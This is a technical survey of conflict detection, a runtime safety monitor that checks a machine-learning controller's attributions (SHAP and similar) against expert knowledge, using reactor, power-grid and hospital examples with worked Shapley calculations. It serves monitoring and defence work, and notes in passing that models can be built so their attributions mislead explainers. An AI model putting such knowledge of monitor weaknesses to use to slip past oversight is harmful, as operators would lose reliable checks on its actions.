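# Checking a Model's Reasons Against Expert Knowledge: Conflict Detection as a Safety Monitor

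## What the monitor is and what it compares

Conflict detection supervises a machine-learning system while it runs. A separate program compares the reasons behind each of the system's proposals with what experts believe about the field, and raises a flag when the two disagree by more than a set amount. It suits settings where a bad proposal can hurt people or wreck equipment, such as power grids, hospitals and chemical plants. Nobody has built a standard version, and studies that use nearly the same words often compare quite different things.

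Suppose a trained controller sets the coolant flow for an industrial reactor. The reactor is running hot, and the controller proposes less coolant. The proposed flow is within all of the plant engineers' limits, so a monitor that contains only those limits lets it through. Explanation software then traces the proposal back to the sensor readings and shows that the high temperature reading had the most influence and lowered the flow, whereas an engineer would expect it to raise the flow. The controller is using a sensible input in the wrong direction, and a conflict detector can catch this before the valve moves.

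### The five parts

The decision model is the trained system under supervision. It takes in sensor readings or a patient's record and outputs a proposed action or a diagnosis. For control problems, it is often trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The other four parts have to finish before anyone or anything carries out the proposed action.

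The explainer receives the same readings, has access to the decision model, and returns an attribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines attribution as assigning a reason to an event, where the reason may lie in the input, the training data or the model's parameters. A conflict detector needs only attribution to the input, which gives each input a number. The number's size shows how much that input moved the output, and its sign shows the direction. In the reactor, temperature gets a large negative number. A common tool is SHAP, software that averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which inputs can be added. The numbers can misreport what drove the output. Researchers call an attribution faithful when it does not have this defect. If the attribution is unfaithful, the detector compares expert knowledge with reasons the model did not use.

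The domain model holds expert knowledge in a form a program can check. Engineers and specialists supply its content in advance. At run time, it takes in the current situation and returns the expected reason, which is the factor that should drive the action and the direction in which it should push. The simplest form is an if-then rule, such as "if the reactor gets hotter, coolant flow should not fall". Another is a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *CausalPulse* (2026), a diagnostic system for factories, learns such graphs from production data, with rules about variable types and process order that restrict it to physically plausible arrows. A Bayesian network adds conditional probabilities to a graph to define a joint distribution over its variables.

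Even one plant can need a lot of expert knowledge. The knowledge graph in *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes through faults, has 680 nodes and 1,157 relations. It covers 22 alarms, 16 fault modes and 11 protective interlocks (automatic mechanisms that override normal control) with 37 override rules. The graph helps a language model plan recovery and does not judge reasons. Its links from operator actions to the variables they affect come closest to expected reasons, but someone would still have to add which readings should affect each action, and in which direction.

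The conflict detector compares the attribution with the expected reason, scores the disagreement, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. It is therefore a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system in operation, rather than a test that engineers run before release. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe the traditional kind, which observes inputs, states and outputs and verifies safety properties that domain experts have formalised. They consider this difficult to apply to neural networks, because a rule about neuron values or layer activations is opaque and not useful to a safety engineer. Attribution can avoid this problem where the inputs are named quantities like temperature and pressure. It helps much less in their own test case, finding the runway in an image taken during landing,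 because few experts hold views about individual pixels.

The final stage is the response, which turns a flag into a decision to carry out the proposal anyway, hold it, replace it with a safe default or pass it to a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, requires designers to specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The deadline is easy to forget, but a correct flag about the reactor is useless if it arrives too late for more coolant to help.

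### Checking the action against expert knowledge

Most monitors in use or under study are action checks, which test the proposed action against limits or rules and do not examine the reasons for it.

The controller monitor in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes only a state and an action, and returns true or false. For a train that can either brake or accelerate, the monitor always permits braking, and permits acceleration only if the state passes a test derived from a formal model of the train. It does not consider why the learning system chose to accelerate. Such a system can include explanations without changing what it compares. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "shield" blocks actions whose risk is too high, and an operator can ask why it forbids an action, such as keeping the current speed with an object ahead. The answer explains why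 the shield blocked the action, but not why the agent proposed it.

Ordinary industrial practice is looser. According to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which draws on seven sessions with practitioners, some teams write domain knowledge as assertions. Some assertions check input statistics against known properties of the field, and others check prediction frequencies in the same way. In five of the seven sessions, though, the knowledge was unwritten, and teams learned of bad outputs through ad hoc consultation or "an angry phone call". Some teams hoped to move to conditional rules for how the model should behave in particular scenarios.

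Conditional rules are also the reason not to oversell the coolant example. A bare flow limit misses the bad proposal, but a rule that forbids cutting the flow above a certain temperature stops it at once, and needs no attribution to do so. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, propose an action check of this richer kind. Their example is a diagnostic aid that many hospitals use. A Bayesian network encodes the protocols of one hospital, and the monitor judges each pair of input and output together, in the light of local circumstances that the aid itself never received. It needs no access to the inside of the aid. The title has "conflict detection" in it, and the conflict lies between a patient's data and the diagnosis, not between two sets of reasons. (The paper contains no practical evaluation, which would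 have required a tested model of a hospital's norms.)

A check on reasons is mainly useful for catching cases in which the action is fine but the reason is not. Suppose the controller raises the coolant flow on a hot afternoon because it is 3 p.m. Every sensible action check would pass this, since the reactor needs the coolant. The fault would show only when the reactor overheated at another time, such as 3 a.m. A check on reasons could reveal the fault beforehand, but because the afternoon's proposal was safe, anyone who counts flags on safe proposals as errors would record a false alarm.

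### Checking the reasons against expert knowledge

This is conflict detection proper, and direct examples are scarcer than the amount of writing on explanation would suggest.

An early form appears in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear approximation around a single prediction. In one experiment, a random quarter of the input features were labeled untrustworthy, and a prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. Simulated users saw only the explanation and distrusted a prediction if the linear approximation changed its output when they discounted the untrustworthy features. With LIME's explanations, they caught most of the untrustworthy predictions without rejecting many good ones. With other explanation methods, they either missed more untrustworthy predictions or rejected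 more good ones. An attribution can evidently contain the information a detector needs. But the untrustworthy features were chosen at random rather than by an expert, and the experiment tested only which inputs a model used, not which way they pushed the prediction. The coolant controller would pass this test because temperature is a trustworthy feature.

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) used engineering knowledge to evaluate several fault-detecting networks. A defect on the outer ring of a bearing makes it vibrate at a frequency that engineers can calculate, and the study treated this frequency and its ten harmonics as the features a good model should use. It then scored how well each network's attributions matched those features. For faults that show up in the vibration spectrum, this score ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their performance on realistic faults.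 This result is encouraging, and it is about the closest available evidence on the subject. However, the study aimed to choose between networks before deployment, and a score that ranks whole networks correctly may be too noisy to judge individual proposals.

A PhD thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, aimed to monitor a system in operation. *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* describes the same work. Each subsystem of a complex machine is placed inside a "reasonableness monitor" that supplements its decisions with commonsense data and rules. Another component combines the explanations into a tree that a person can trace to find what supports a decision. The thesis applied this method to wrong labels in data from semi-autonomous vehicles. The monitors use mostly everyday knowledge, whereas monitors in a plant or a hospital would need specialist knowledge.

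### Checking the reasons against the model itself

Some monitors compare a model's reasons with the model's own rules and use no outside knowledge. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) describes one for software that uses decision trees to detect cyberattacks on solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. For each alert, the system extracts the path of rules that led to the decision and separately computes SHAP attributions. It then scores whether the two involve the same features, whether they agree in direction, and how much of the total attribution the shared features account for.

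In a simulation with 121 malicious events, the average score was 44.6 percent, and 55 alerts (45.5 percent) fell below the threshold of 50 and went to an analyst as "unverified". Yet the attack detector had shown a precision above 99 percent in earlier tests. If its precision was similar in the simulation, nearly all of those 55 alerts were correct, and a low score was almost no evidence of error. A high score would not settle much either. If a coolant controller had an internal rule to cut the flow in the heat, and the attribution reported exactly this, the two would agree perfectly even though the rule is wrong.

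Two related ideas can miss bad reasoning when it is consistent with the model's own behaviour. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the reasoning that a driving model writes out with the path it then plans. The study labels safety separately from consistency, which is sensible because a model can write down a bad plan and follow it exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses "mechanistic anomaly detection", which uses a network's internals to flag actions it takes for reasons that are unusual for that network. This method doesn't require experts to write down what good reasons look like, but it would not flag a controller that has always cut the coolant in the heat.

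### Where the idea came from

Programs built on expert knowledge monitored machines long before anyone needed to monitor a neural network. Stefik, Birnbaum and colleagues (1982) explained that such programs are called "knowledge-based" because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use. Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, described an expert system for diagnosing and treating accidents in nuclear reactors. Dvorak and Kuipers (1989), in *Model-based monitoring of dynamic systems*, addressed refineries and power generation, where few quantities are observable, the values keep changing and diagnosis has to happen while the plant runs. Later work included alert systems for production plants that compared sensor readings with a probability model of normal operation.

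Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, proposed using such knowledge-based systems to monitor other AI systems. In her framework, people write down how they expect an AI system to work in a given setting as prescriptions, and a monitor flags any output that does not adhere to them. She argues that this standard has to come from human knowledge and not from data alone, because training a second model on data from the same process would only produce another model like the one under supervision. She also separates monitoring from deciding what is good. The monitor only checks outputs against its prescriptions, so it will flag the wrong things if the prescriptions are wrong.

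Onnes gives a practical reason for comparing the two systems at run time. Comparing their whole behaviour in advance would require running both for every possible outcome or having full access to the AI system, and neither is usually possible for the monitor's owner. Checking each output as it appears avoids this problem and still works if the AI system keeps learning after release. Her monitor is strictly an action check, since it receives inputs and outputs but no attributions. Conflict detection on reasons keeps her architecture and adds an explainer.

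### Why energy operators want reasons

The demand for that extra component is clear in energy systems. Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, give two examples. The first is a controller that decides when to charge and discharge an energy store. Experts and householders need to understand its learned rules before they will trust it. The second is emergency control of frequency and voltage on a transmission grid, where humans react too slowly and existing rule-based systems are too inflexible. Operators need to find the controller's actions convincing, and investigators need to be able to reconstruct what happened if something fails. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, also count the opacity of these models among the obstacles to using them on real grids.

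Butt and Schäfer do not dwell on one problem with the emergency case. People who are too slow to choose the action are probably also too slow to read an explanation of it. Someone has to decide beforehand what a good explanation would look like, so that a program can check it instead.

Current studies mostly leave it to people to interpret a model's explanations. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, by Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, examines a learned controller for the central cooling system of a metal-processing site. On a year of unseen data, the controller cut energy costs by 15.7 percent compared with conventional rules. SHAP showed that temperatures inside the system dominated its decisions, while electricity price and weather had only a minor influence. One engineer may find this reassuring, while another may wonder why electricity price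 has so little influence on a controller meant to save money. Whether this counts as a conflict depends on what reason someone recorded as expected before seeing the result.

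## Attributing a proposed action to its inputs

Whether the weak influence of electricity price counts as a conflict also depends on how the software measured influence. SHAP has several methods for this, and they can attribute the same action to different inputs.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the inputs take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the payout. The value for input $i$ is

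$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, and $S$ is any subset that excludes $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the change in that average when $i$ is also known. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the inputs.

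Suppose the reactor controller reads only temperature and pressure, and its average proposal is 50 litres of coolant per second. With only today's high temperature revealed, the average falls to 40. With only the pressure revealed, it rises to 55. With both revealed, the proposal is 42. Revealing temperature first changes the flow by −10, and revealing it after pressure changes the flow by −13, so temperature's attribution is the average of the two, −11.5. The same calculation gives pressure +3.5. The two attributions add up to −8, the change from 50 to 42.

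For a linear model, the formula reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the input's value and its average, as Thackshanaramana (2026) notes in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*. If a sound controller adds coolant as the reactor heats up, temperature will therefore have a negative attribution whenever the reactor is cooler than average. A detector has to use the sensor reading to interpret the sign.

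Exact values require a lot of computation. A controller with 27 inputs has about 67 million groups $S$ for each input, so general-purpose software samples some of the groups and estimates the rest.

### What to attribute when the output is an action

If the controller outputs a number, such as a flow rate, the obvious choice is to attribute that number to the inputs. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues do this for simulated robots in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The action equals the average action plus the Shapley values of all the inputs, and a robot with eight motors gets a separate set of values for each motor. The average is taken over background data, a set of recorded situations that also supplies substitutes for missing inputs. The attribution therefore explains why the controller proposed this flow rate rather than its average one, even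 if the average is of no interest. An engineer can make the comparison more useful by choosing the background data, for example by using only records of normal operation.

Other controllers choose from a list of options, such as "raise the flow", "hold it" and "cut it". They give each option a probability or an estimated value, which is the reward likely to follow from it. Attributing only the chosen option's value can mislead a monitor. Suppose the reactor is overheating, so every option has a low value. High temperature contributes −8 to the value of raising the flow and −20 to the value of holding it. The controller rightly raises the flow, but the −8 alone makes high temperature look like a reason against doing so, and a detector would flag a sound decision.

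The difference between the two options removes the problem. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of $v$, so an input's attribution for a difference is the difference of its attributions:

$$\phi_i(\text{raise} - \text{hold}) = \phi_i(\text{raise}) - \phi_i(\text{hold})$$

Temperature gets −8 − (−20) = +12, which correctly shows that temperature counts towards raising the flow rather than holding it. The subtraction needs no further model runs, provided both attributions used the same background data and the same method for missing inputs.

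Probabilities have a related weakness. Because they sum to one, an input that adds 0.2 to the probability of "raise" must take 0.2 from the other options. The attribution for "raise" doesn't show whether that came from "hold" or from "cut", and the difference may matter a great deal to a safety engineer. Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, use the term "contrastive" for explanations that address the question "Why not another action?" Expert rules often have this form, since a rule about when to raise the flow is usually a rule about when holding it isn't enough. The monitor's designers should name the alternative in advance, so that no one can try different options after a flag until one gives an explanation they like.

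Engelhardt and colleagues also mention the total reward over a whole run as a target. Using it would show which inputs matter to the outcome and not just to the action, but they left this for later work because it needs more computation.

### Inputs that move together

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate $v(S)$ when some inputs are missing. A model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the missing ones.

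Interventional (or marginal) methods draw the missing inputs from the background data without regard to the known ones, while conditional methods draw values that typically accompany the known ones. The choice makes a large difference even for a model as simple as $f(x) = x_1$, which returns the first input and ignores the second. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, and both average 50 and are 80 today.

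| Known inputs | Average output, filled in independently | Average output, filled in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| $x_1$ only | 80 | 80 |
| $x_2$ only | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

With independent filling, revealing $x_1$ always adds 30 and revealing $x_2$ adds nothing, so $x_1$ gets all 30 units of credit. With correlated filling, whichever input is revealed first adds 30 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 15, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

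The unused input can get credit even if it is not an exact copy of the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers the same model with inputs that are 0 or 1 and agree with some fixed probability. If they agree 90 percent of the time and both are 1 in the case being explained, the conditional method gives the unused input 40 percent of the credit.

The choice between independent and correlated filling can decide whether a detector raises a flag. If the reactor's temperature followed the clock perfectly in the recorded data, independent filling gives the clock all the credit for the controller's decision to raise the coolant flow because it is 3 p.m., and the detector flags the proposal. Correlated filling gives half the credit to temperature, which may be enough to satisfy a rule that temperature should drive the flow. Correlated filling can also produce a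 false conflict. If a sound controller reads only the temperature, correlated filling in the same data gives half the credit to the clock, which violates a rule that the time of day should not matter.

Researchers disagree about which method to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because independent filling tests the model on points that never occur and can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers welcome credit for an unused input, since it can reveal indirect influence. For example, an auditor looking for discrimination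 might want to know that a postcode is standing in for race. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values, so a monitor's designers can't assume that all tools for controllers use the same method.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right method depends on the question, since interventional values describe a particular model and conditional values describe the correlations in the data. A conflict detector should therefore normally use interventional values, because its purpose is to find out what the controller relies on, and the 3 p.m. fault causes harm when the correlation breaks.

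### Impossible combinations of inputs

Independent filling still has the defect that Aas and colleagues identified. In a boiler full of saturated steam, for example, temperature determines pressure, so software that samples the two separately runs the controller on states that can't exist, where training never constrained its output.

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) address this with *RelShap*, which permits only combinations of input values that follow the database's rules. Their example is a rejected loan applicant aged 35. In the records, each age belongs to one life stage, but Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling version, also tested 35-year-olds with the life stage "older" and ranked life stage as the most influential input. RelShap gave life stage a score of zero and ranked age first.

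To test which method's answers were more accurate, Lee and colleagues also built a model with a known answer. For every possible applicant, its output depended only on whether the applicant was over 50. An extra term that varied with life stage affected the output only for impossible combinations of inputs. Kernel SHAP broke the age rule in 31.8 percent of the groups it evaluated, a conditional method in 4.8 percent, and a method that stays close to the observed data in 5.1 percent. RelShap never broke it. As the researchers strengthened the extra term, Kernel SHAP gave more and more credit to life stage, while RelShap always ranked age first.

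One could reply that Kernel SHAP made no mistake, because the model does respond to life stage on inputs nobody will ever submit. That defence seems weak for a lender, but it is better for a power plant, where a broken sensor can report a physically impossible combination of readings and the controller will act on it.

Across nine datasets, standard methods broke at least one dependency between inputs in an average of roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the groups they evaluated. RelShap assumes its rules are correct, so a false rule learned from a small dataset would distort the explanation. In the exact-copy example, each input determines the other, so RelShap's definition leads to the same 15–15 split as the conditional method and doesn't settle which input deserves the credit.

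### Influences that cancel

An input can also matter to a decision and receive no credit because another input opposes it. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. (Their "conflicts" are between inputs, not between a model and experts.) A single artificial neuron estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain, $x_1$, raises the risk. Pain that worsens with breathing, $x_2$, lowers it, because it makes a cardiac cause less likely. The neuron computes

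$$\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A patient with both symptoms has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to changes in the inputs, give both symptoms a score of zero. Yet without the second symptom the output would have been 0.9. A hospital's detector that expected chest pain to count would find it missing and flag the case, although the neuron had weighed both symptoms sensibly.

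Shapley values do better here because they show both influences, though at half their full size. With zero as the substitute for a missing symptom, chest pain adds 0.9 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, for an average of +0.45. The other symptom gets −0.45.

Shapley values can still hide opposing effects of a single input. If high temperature raises the coolant flow through one part of a network and lowers it by the same amount through another, the temperature's Shapley value may be zero. Dejl and colleagues designed CAFE, a method that reports the positive and negative influence of each input separately. They found that, on average, 49 percent of the neurons in a common type of network were involved in cancellations that gradient-based methods neglect. Many of these cancellations may barely affect the final output, so this figure doesn't mean that half of all explanations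 are wrong. In their faithfulness tests on real data, CAFE was competitive with other methods and ran more than ten times faster than the sampling-based ones.

### Testing faithfulness

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that an explanation of an opaque model can't always be perfectly faithful and complete, because it would then equal the model. This objection is stronger against completeness than against faithfulness, and a conflict detector can work from a partial explanation if the part it checks is right. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead, as Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) discuss in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*.

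Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP on six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making robots swim, hop and walk. They scored each input's importance by averaging the absolute size of its attributions over 1,000 moments. Then they replaced the trained controller's inputs with their averages, one input at a time, and measured performance over 100 runs. If SHAP importance reflects how much the controller depends on each input, performance should be lower when a more important input is replaced, so the correlation between importance and performance should be near −1.

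| Task | Correlation between an input's importance and performance without it |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | −0.829 |
| Two-legged walker | −0.687 |
| Ant | −0.557 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.530 |
| Hopper | −0.036 |

SHAP clearly failed on the hopper, where hiding almost any input ruined performance, regardless of its SHAP score. In other tasks too, hiding a low-scoring input sometimes made a robot fall over. The researchers suspect this happens mainly in unstable tasks, where a small change in action can be irreversible.

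The test compares different quantities, because SHAP attributed the action to its inputs while the researchers measured the action's consequences. An attribution can be perfectly faithful to the action and still give a low score to an input the robot needs to stay upright. A power grid close to collapse resembles the hopper more than the swimmer, so a detector shouldn't ignore an input just because its attribution is small.

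Errors fell quickly as the researchers added records to the background data, and by their measure five records were enough. The method was slow on the more complex tasks, where explaining 1,000 moments took hours, or several seconds for each. The researchers also warn against reading meaning into sudden jumps in attribution. In the swimmer, one input's attribution swung from strongly positive to strongly negative only because the action had reversed.

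Explanations can be tested against physics when the correct answer is known. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, trained networks to predict the active power at each point of a standard test grid. The equation for active power contains the voltage and voltage angle at that point and its direct neighbours, but not reactive power (the power that oscillates between source and load without doing work). As a further check, the researchers added a dummy input of randomly shuffled values.

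At the one point they examined in detail, the explanation matched the physics. Voltage angle ranked first, the dummy input got zero attribution, and influence stopped at the direct neighbours. But when they combined attributions across the whole grid, reactive power ranked first. Reactive power correlates with active power at 0.722, and the network had learned to use this correlation. An engineer who checked only the combined attributions would see a conflict that the individual explanation did not show. A runtime detector works with individual explanations, but one point on one grid is weak evidence that they are generally sound.

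The researchers next studied the harder problem of predicting whether a grid will survive a fault, where no equation gives the correct explanation. Two different attribution methods agreed that the network relied mostly on whether each point was a load or an inverter (a device that feeds solar or wind power into the grid). Inputs such as power flow and line properties hardly mattered. Removing inputs supported this. A model given only the type of each point reached an R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect prediction, while one given only the continuous inputs reached about 0.02. An engineer might have expected power flow to matter most, and a detector built on that expectation would constantly report conflicts even though the attributions were faithful. Determining whether the explanation, the model or the expectation is wrong takes further work.

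### When accurate models disagree

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP attributions only on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was higher between two tree-based models (0.676) than between a tree-based model and the logistic regression (0.415).

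On data about criminal defendants, for example, prior convictions ranked first among the inputs to XGBoost, a tree-based model, for people it rated high-risk, while age ranked first in logistic regression for the same people. A detector with the rule "prior convictions should matter most" would flag the logistic regression model and pass XGBoost.

The paper attributes the disagreement to the type of model. Trees can learn that two inputs matter in combination, whereas a linear model gives each input a fixed weight. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the paper claims. With identical training data, agreement between XGBoost models with different random seeds was 1.000 with no variation, while agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds may have produced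 identical models. In another comparison, agreement between pairs of neural networks fell below the 0.5 threshold 34.4 percent of the time, which suggests that randomness in training also affects agreement.

To show which explanations are stable, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score. It is the average correlation $\rho$ between the attributions of every pair among $k$ models that make the same prediction:

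$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x), \phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

A fifth model agreed with four others 89.2 percent of the time when the four scored above 0.7, and 34.1 percent of the time when they scored below 0.5. The paper describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees, and suggests sending low-scoring cases to a person. The score requires several trained models, which many plants won't have.

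A low score doesn't justify dismissing a flag, because the score measures agreement between models, while conflict detection requires an attribution that is faithful to the one model in charge. For example, if four controllers raise the coolant flow because of the temperature and the installed one raises it because of the clock, the score will be low even though the flag is correct.

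## Writing expert knowledge in a form that can be checked

A faithful attribution shows what moved the controller's output, but plant engineers mostly know what affects the reactor. "More coolant lowers the temperature" is a fact about the plant, and it doesn't by itself specify how the controller should respond to its temperature sensor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Someone has to translate the engineers' causal knowledge into expected reasons before a detector can compare it with the attributions.

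### From causal effects to expected reasons

For a simple reactor, the translation takes a few lines of algebra. Let $T$ be the temperature now, $h$ the heat added before the next reading, $u$ the coolant flow, and $b$ the cooling power, which is the number of degrees that one unit of flow removes. Then

$$T_{\text{next}} = T + h - b\,u$$

This is a causal model of the plant, and it contains no advice. To get advice, the engineers have to add a goal, such as a target temperature $T^*$. Setting $T_{\text{next}} = T^*$ and solving for the flow gives

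$$u = \frac{T + h - T^*}{b}$$

The flow should therefore rise by $1/b$ for each degree that $T$ rises. Suppose the target is 300 degrees, the reactor is at 310, the reaction will add 10 and $b$ is 0.5. The right flow is then 40, and it would be 42 if the reactor were at 311.

The same reasoning works for any input $x$, because the flow has to cancel whatever $x$ does to the temperature:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = -\,\frac{\partial T_{\text{next}}/\partial x}{\partial T_{\text{next}}/\partial u}$$

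Coolant lowers the temperature, so anything that raises the temperature should make the controller increase the coolant flow. If the controller ran a heater instead, every expected change in its output would reverse, even though the reactor would respond to its own temperature as before.

The rule "flow should rise with coolant temperature" is true only while the reactor needs cooling. Warmer coolant removes less heat, so $b$ falls. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the right flow in the example from 40 to 50. But if the reactor is at 285 degrees and will reach only 295 without cooling, the formula gives −10 with the cooler coolant and −12.5 with the warmer, which reverses the direction. A pump can't run backwards, so the right flow is zero in both cases and coolant temperature should have no influence. The domain model has to record where the rule applies as well as its direction, or the detector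 will flag a controller that correctly keeps the flow at zero.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) builds a graph of a greenhouse in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign taken from the governing equations. Ventilation lowers humidity only if the outside air is drier, so the arrow from ventilation to humidity carries that condition. A detector should therefore treat high humidity as a reason to increase ventilation on a dry day but not on a wet one.

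Their greenhouse example also shows that the expected reason for an action may be a forecast rather than a current reading. The upper limit is 25°C and the temperature is 22°C, but the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28°C three steps later, so a controller that plans ahead starts cooling at once. A domain model that requires a high temperature reading for every decision to cool would cause a false alarm. It should include the forecast as an expected reason, but an attribution method can assign importance to the forecast only if the controller receives it as an input.

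Few plants can be described in one line of algebra, but a computer can do a similar translation. The controllers that Naagarajan and colleagues study choose each action by solving an optimisation problem with explicit limits. The explanation program relaxes one limit and solves the problem again. If the action changes, that limit was a cause of it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't solve such a problem, but engineers could still solve a separate model of the plant and use the results as expected reasons, provided that the model and the controller optimise for the same goal. For example, electricity price has a weak influence on the cooling controller described earlier. Price has no effect on temperature, so it can be an expected reason only if the domain model includes the cost of energy.

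Predictions and diagnoses need less translation, because the model's output estimates the thing experts know about. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) give the example of body mass index (BMI) in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*. Eating more raises BMI, so a model's prediction should rise with calorie intake. If the training data contain only fit runners who eat a lot, the model may learn the opposite. Kancheti and colleagues train networks so that an input's effect on the prediction has the shape experts expect of its effect on the real outcome. A detector could check a trained model against the same expectations.

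### Directions, exclusions, rules and graphs

Experts can often describe the shape of an effect without knowing the exact function, so the simplest forms of knowledge are fairly easy to collect.

| Form | Example for the reactor | Attribution that would conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Required direction | Flow rises with reactor temperature | A hotter-than-average reading lowers the flow |
| Input that must not matter | Time of day has no effect on flow | The clock has a sizeable influence |
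| If-then rule | If the reactor needs cooling, flow rises with coolant temperature | Warmer-than-average coolant lowers the flow in a hot reactor |
| Causal graph | Outdoor temperature affects coolant temperature, which affects reactor temperature | Depends on which of these the controller can read |

A rule that gives only one direction for an effect may be too crude for medicine. Kancheti and colleagues list U-shaped effects for cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure, and a J-shaped relationship between alcohol and heart disease. In these cases, the expected direction changes at the bottom of the curve, so the rule must also state the turning point.

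Rules can also cover several sensors or a stretch of time. *Exploring Data and Knowledge combined Anomaly Explanation of Multivariate Industrial Data* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sorts constraints on sensor data by whether they concern one sensor or several, and one moment or an interval. These constraints test the readings, not the reasons for acting on them, but expected reasons can vary in the same ways. For example, a good controller might respond to how fast the temperature is rising, even while the temperature is still normal.

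The graph in the last row of the table needs the most care. On a hot day the coolant arrives warmer, so an engineer may say that outdoor temperature should raise the flow. This is a total effect, which includes the effect through coolant temperature. If the controller reads the coolant temperature directly, the outdoor temperature may provide no further information, and its direct effect on the flow should be zero. Interventional Shapley values reflect how the model uses each input, not how one input affects another in the world. A detector that compared them with the engineer's total effect would report a false conflict. Kancheti and colleagues therefore have experts specify whether a prior concerns a direct or a total effect.

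*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) avoids the mismatch by including the causal relationships between inputs in the attribution. Outdoor temperature would then get credit for its effect through the coolant. This may be an improvement for a person trying to understand a prediction, but it has a serious drawback for a detector. The attribution and the domain model would contain the same causal graph, so a mistake in the graph could pass unnoticed.

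### Action influence models

An ordinary causal graph does not represent the controller's choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds them with an "action influence model", in which each arrow is associated with an action. Its main example is a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, simplified to four actions and nine variables.

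People first draw the graph by hand. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots, but only through the action "build supply depot". Each variable has a separate equation for every action that influences it. The equation for this example is $F_{S,A_s}(W)$, where $S$ is the number of depots, $A_s$ the action of building one and $W$ the number of workers. The equations are regressions that the software fits during training, using records of the state before and after each action.

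The software explains why the program built a depot by following the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward. More depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. If the chain is long, the explanation keeps only the first and last links.

To answer the question "why not build barracks instead?", the software also uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In that simulation there are three supply depots, but at present there is only one. The answer is therefore that the program needed more depots, given its goal of destroying the enemy.

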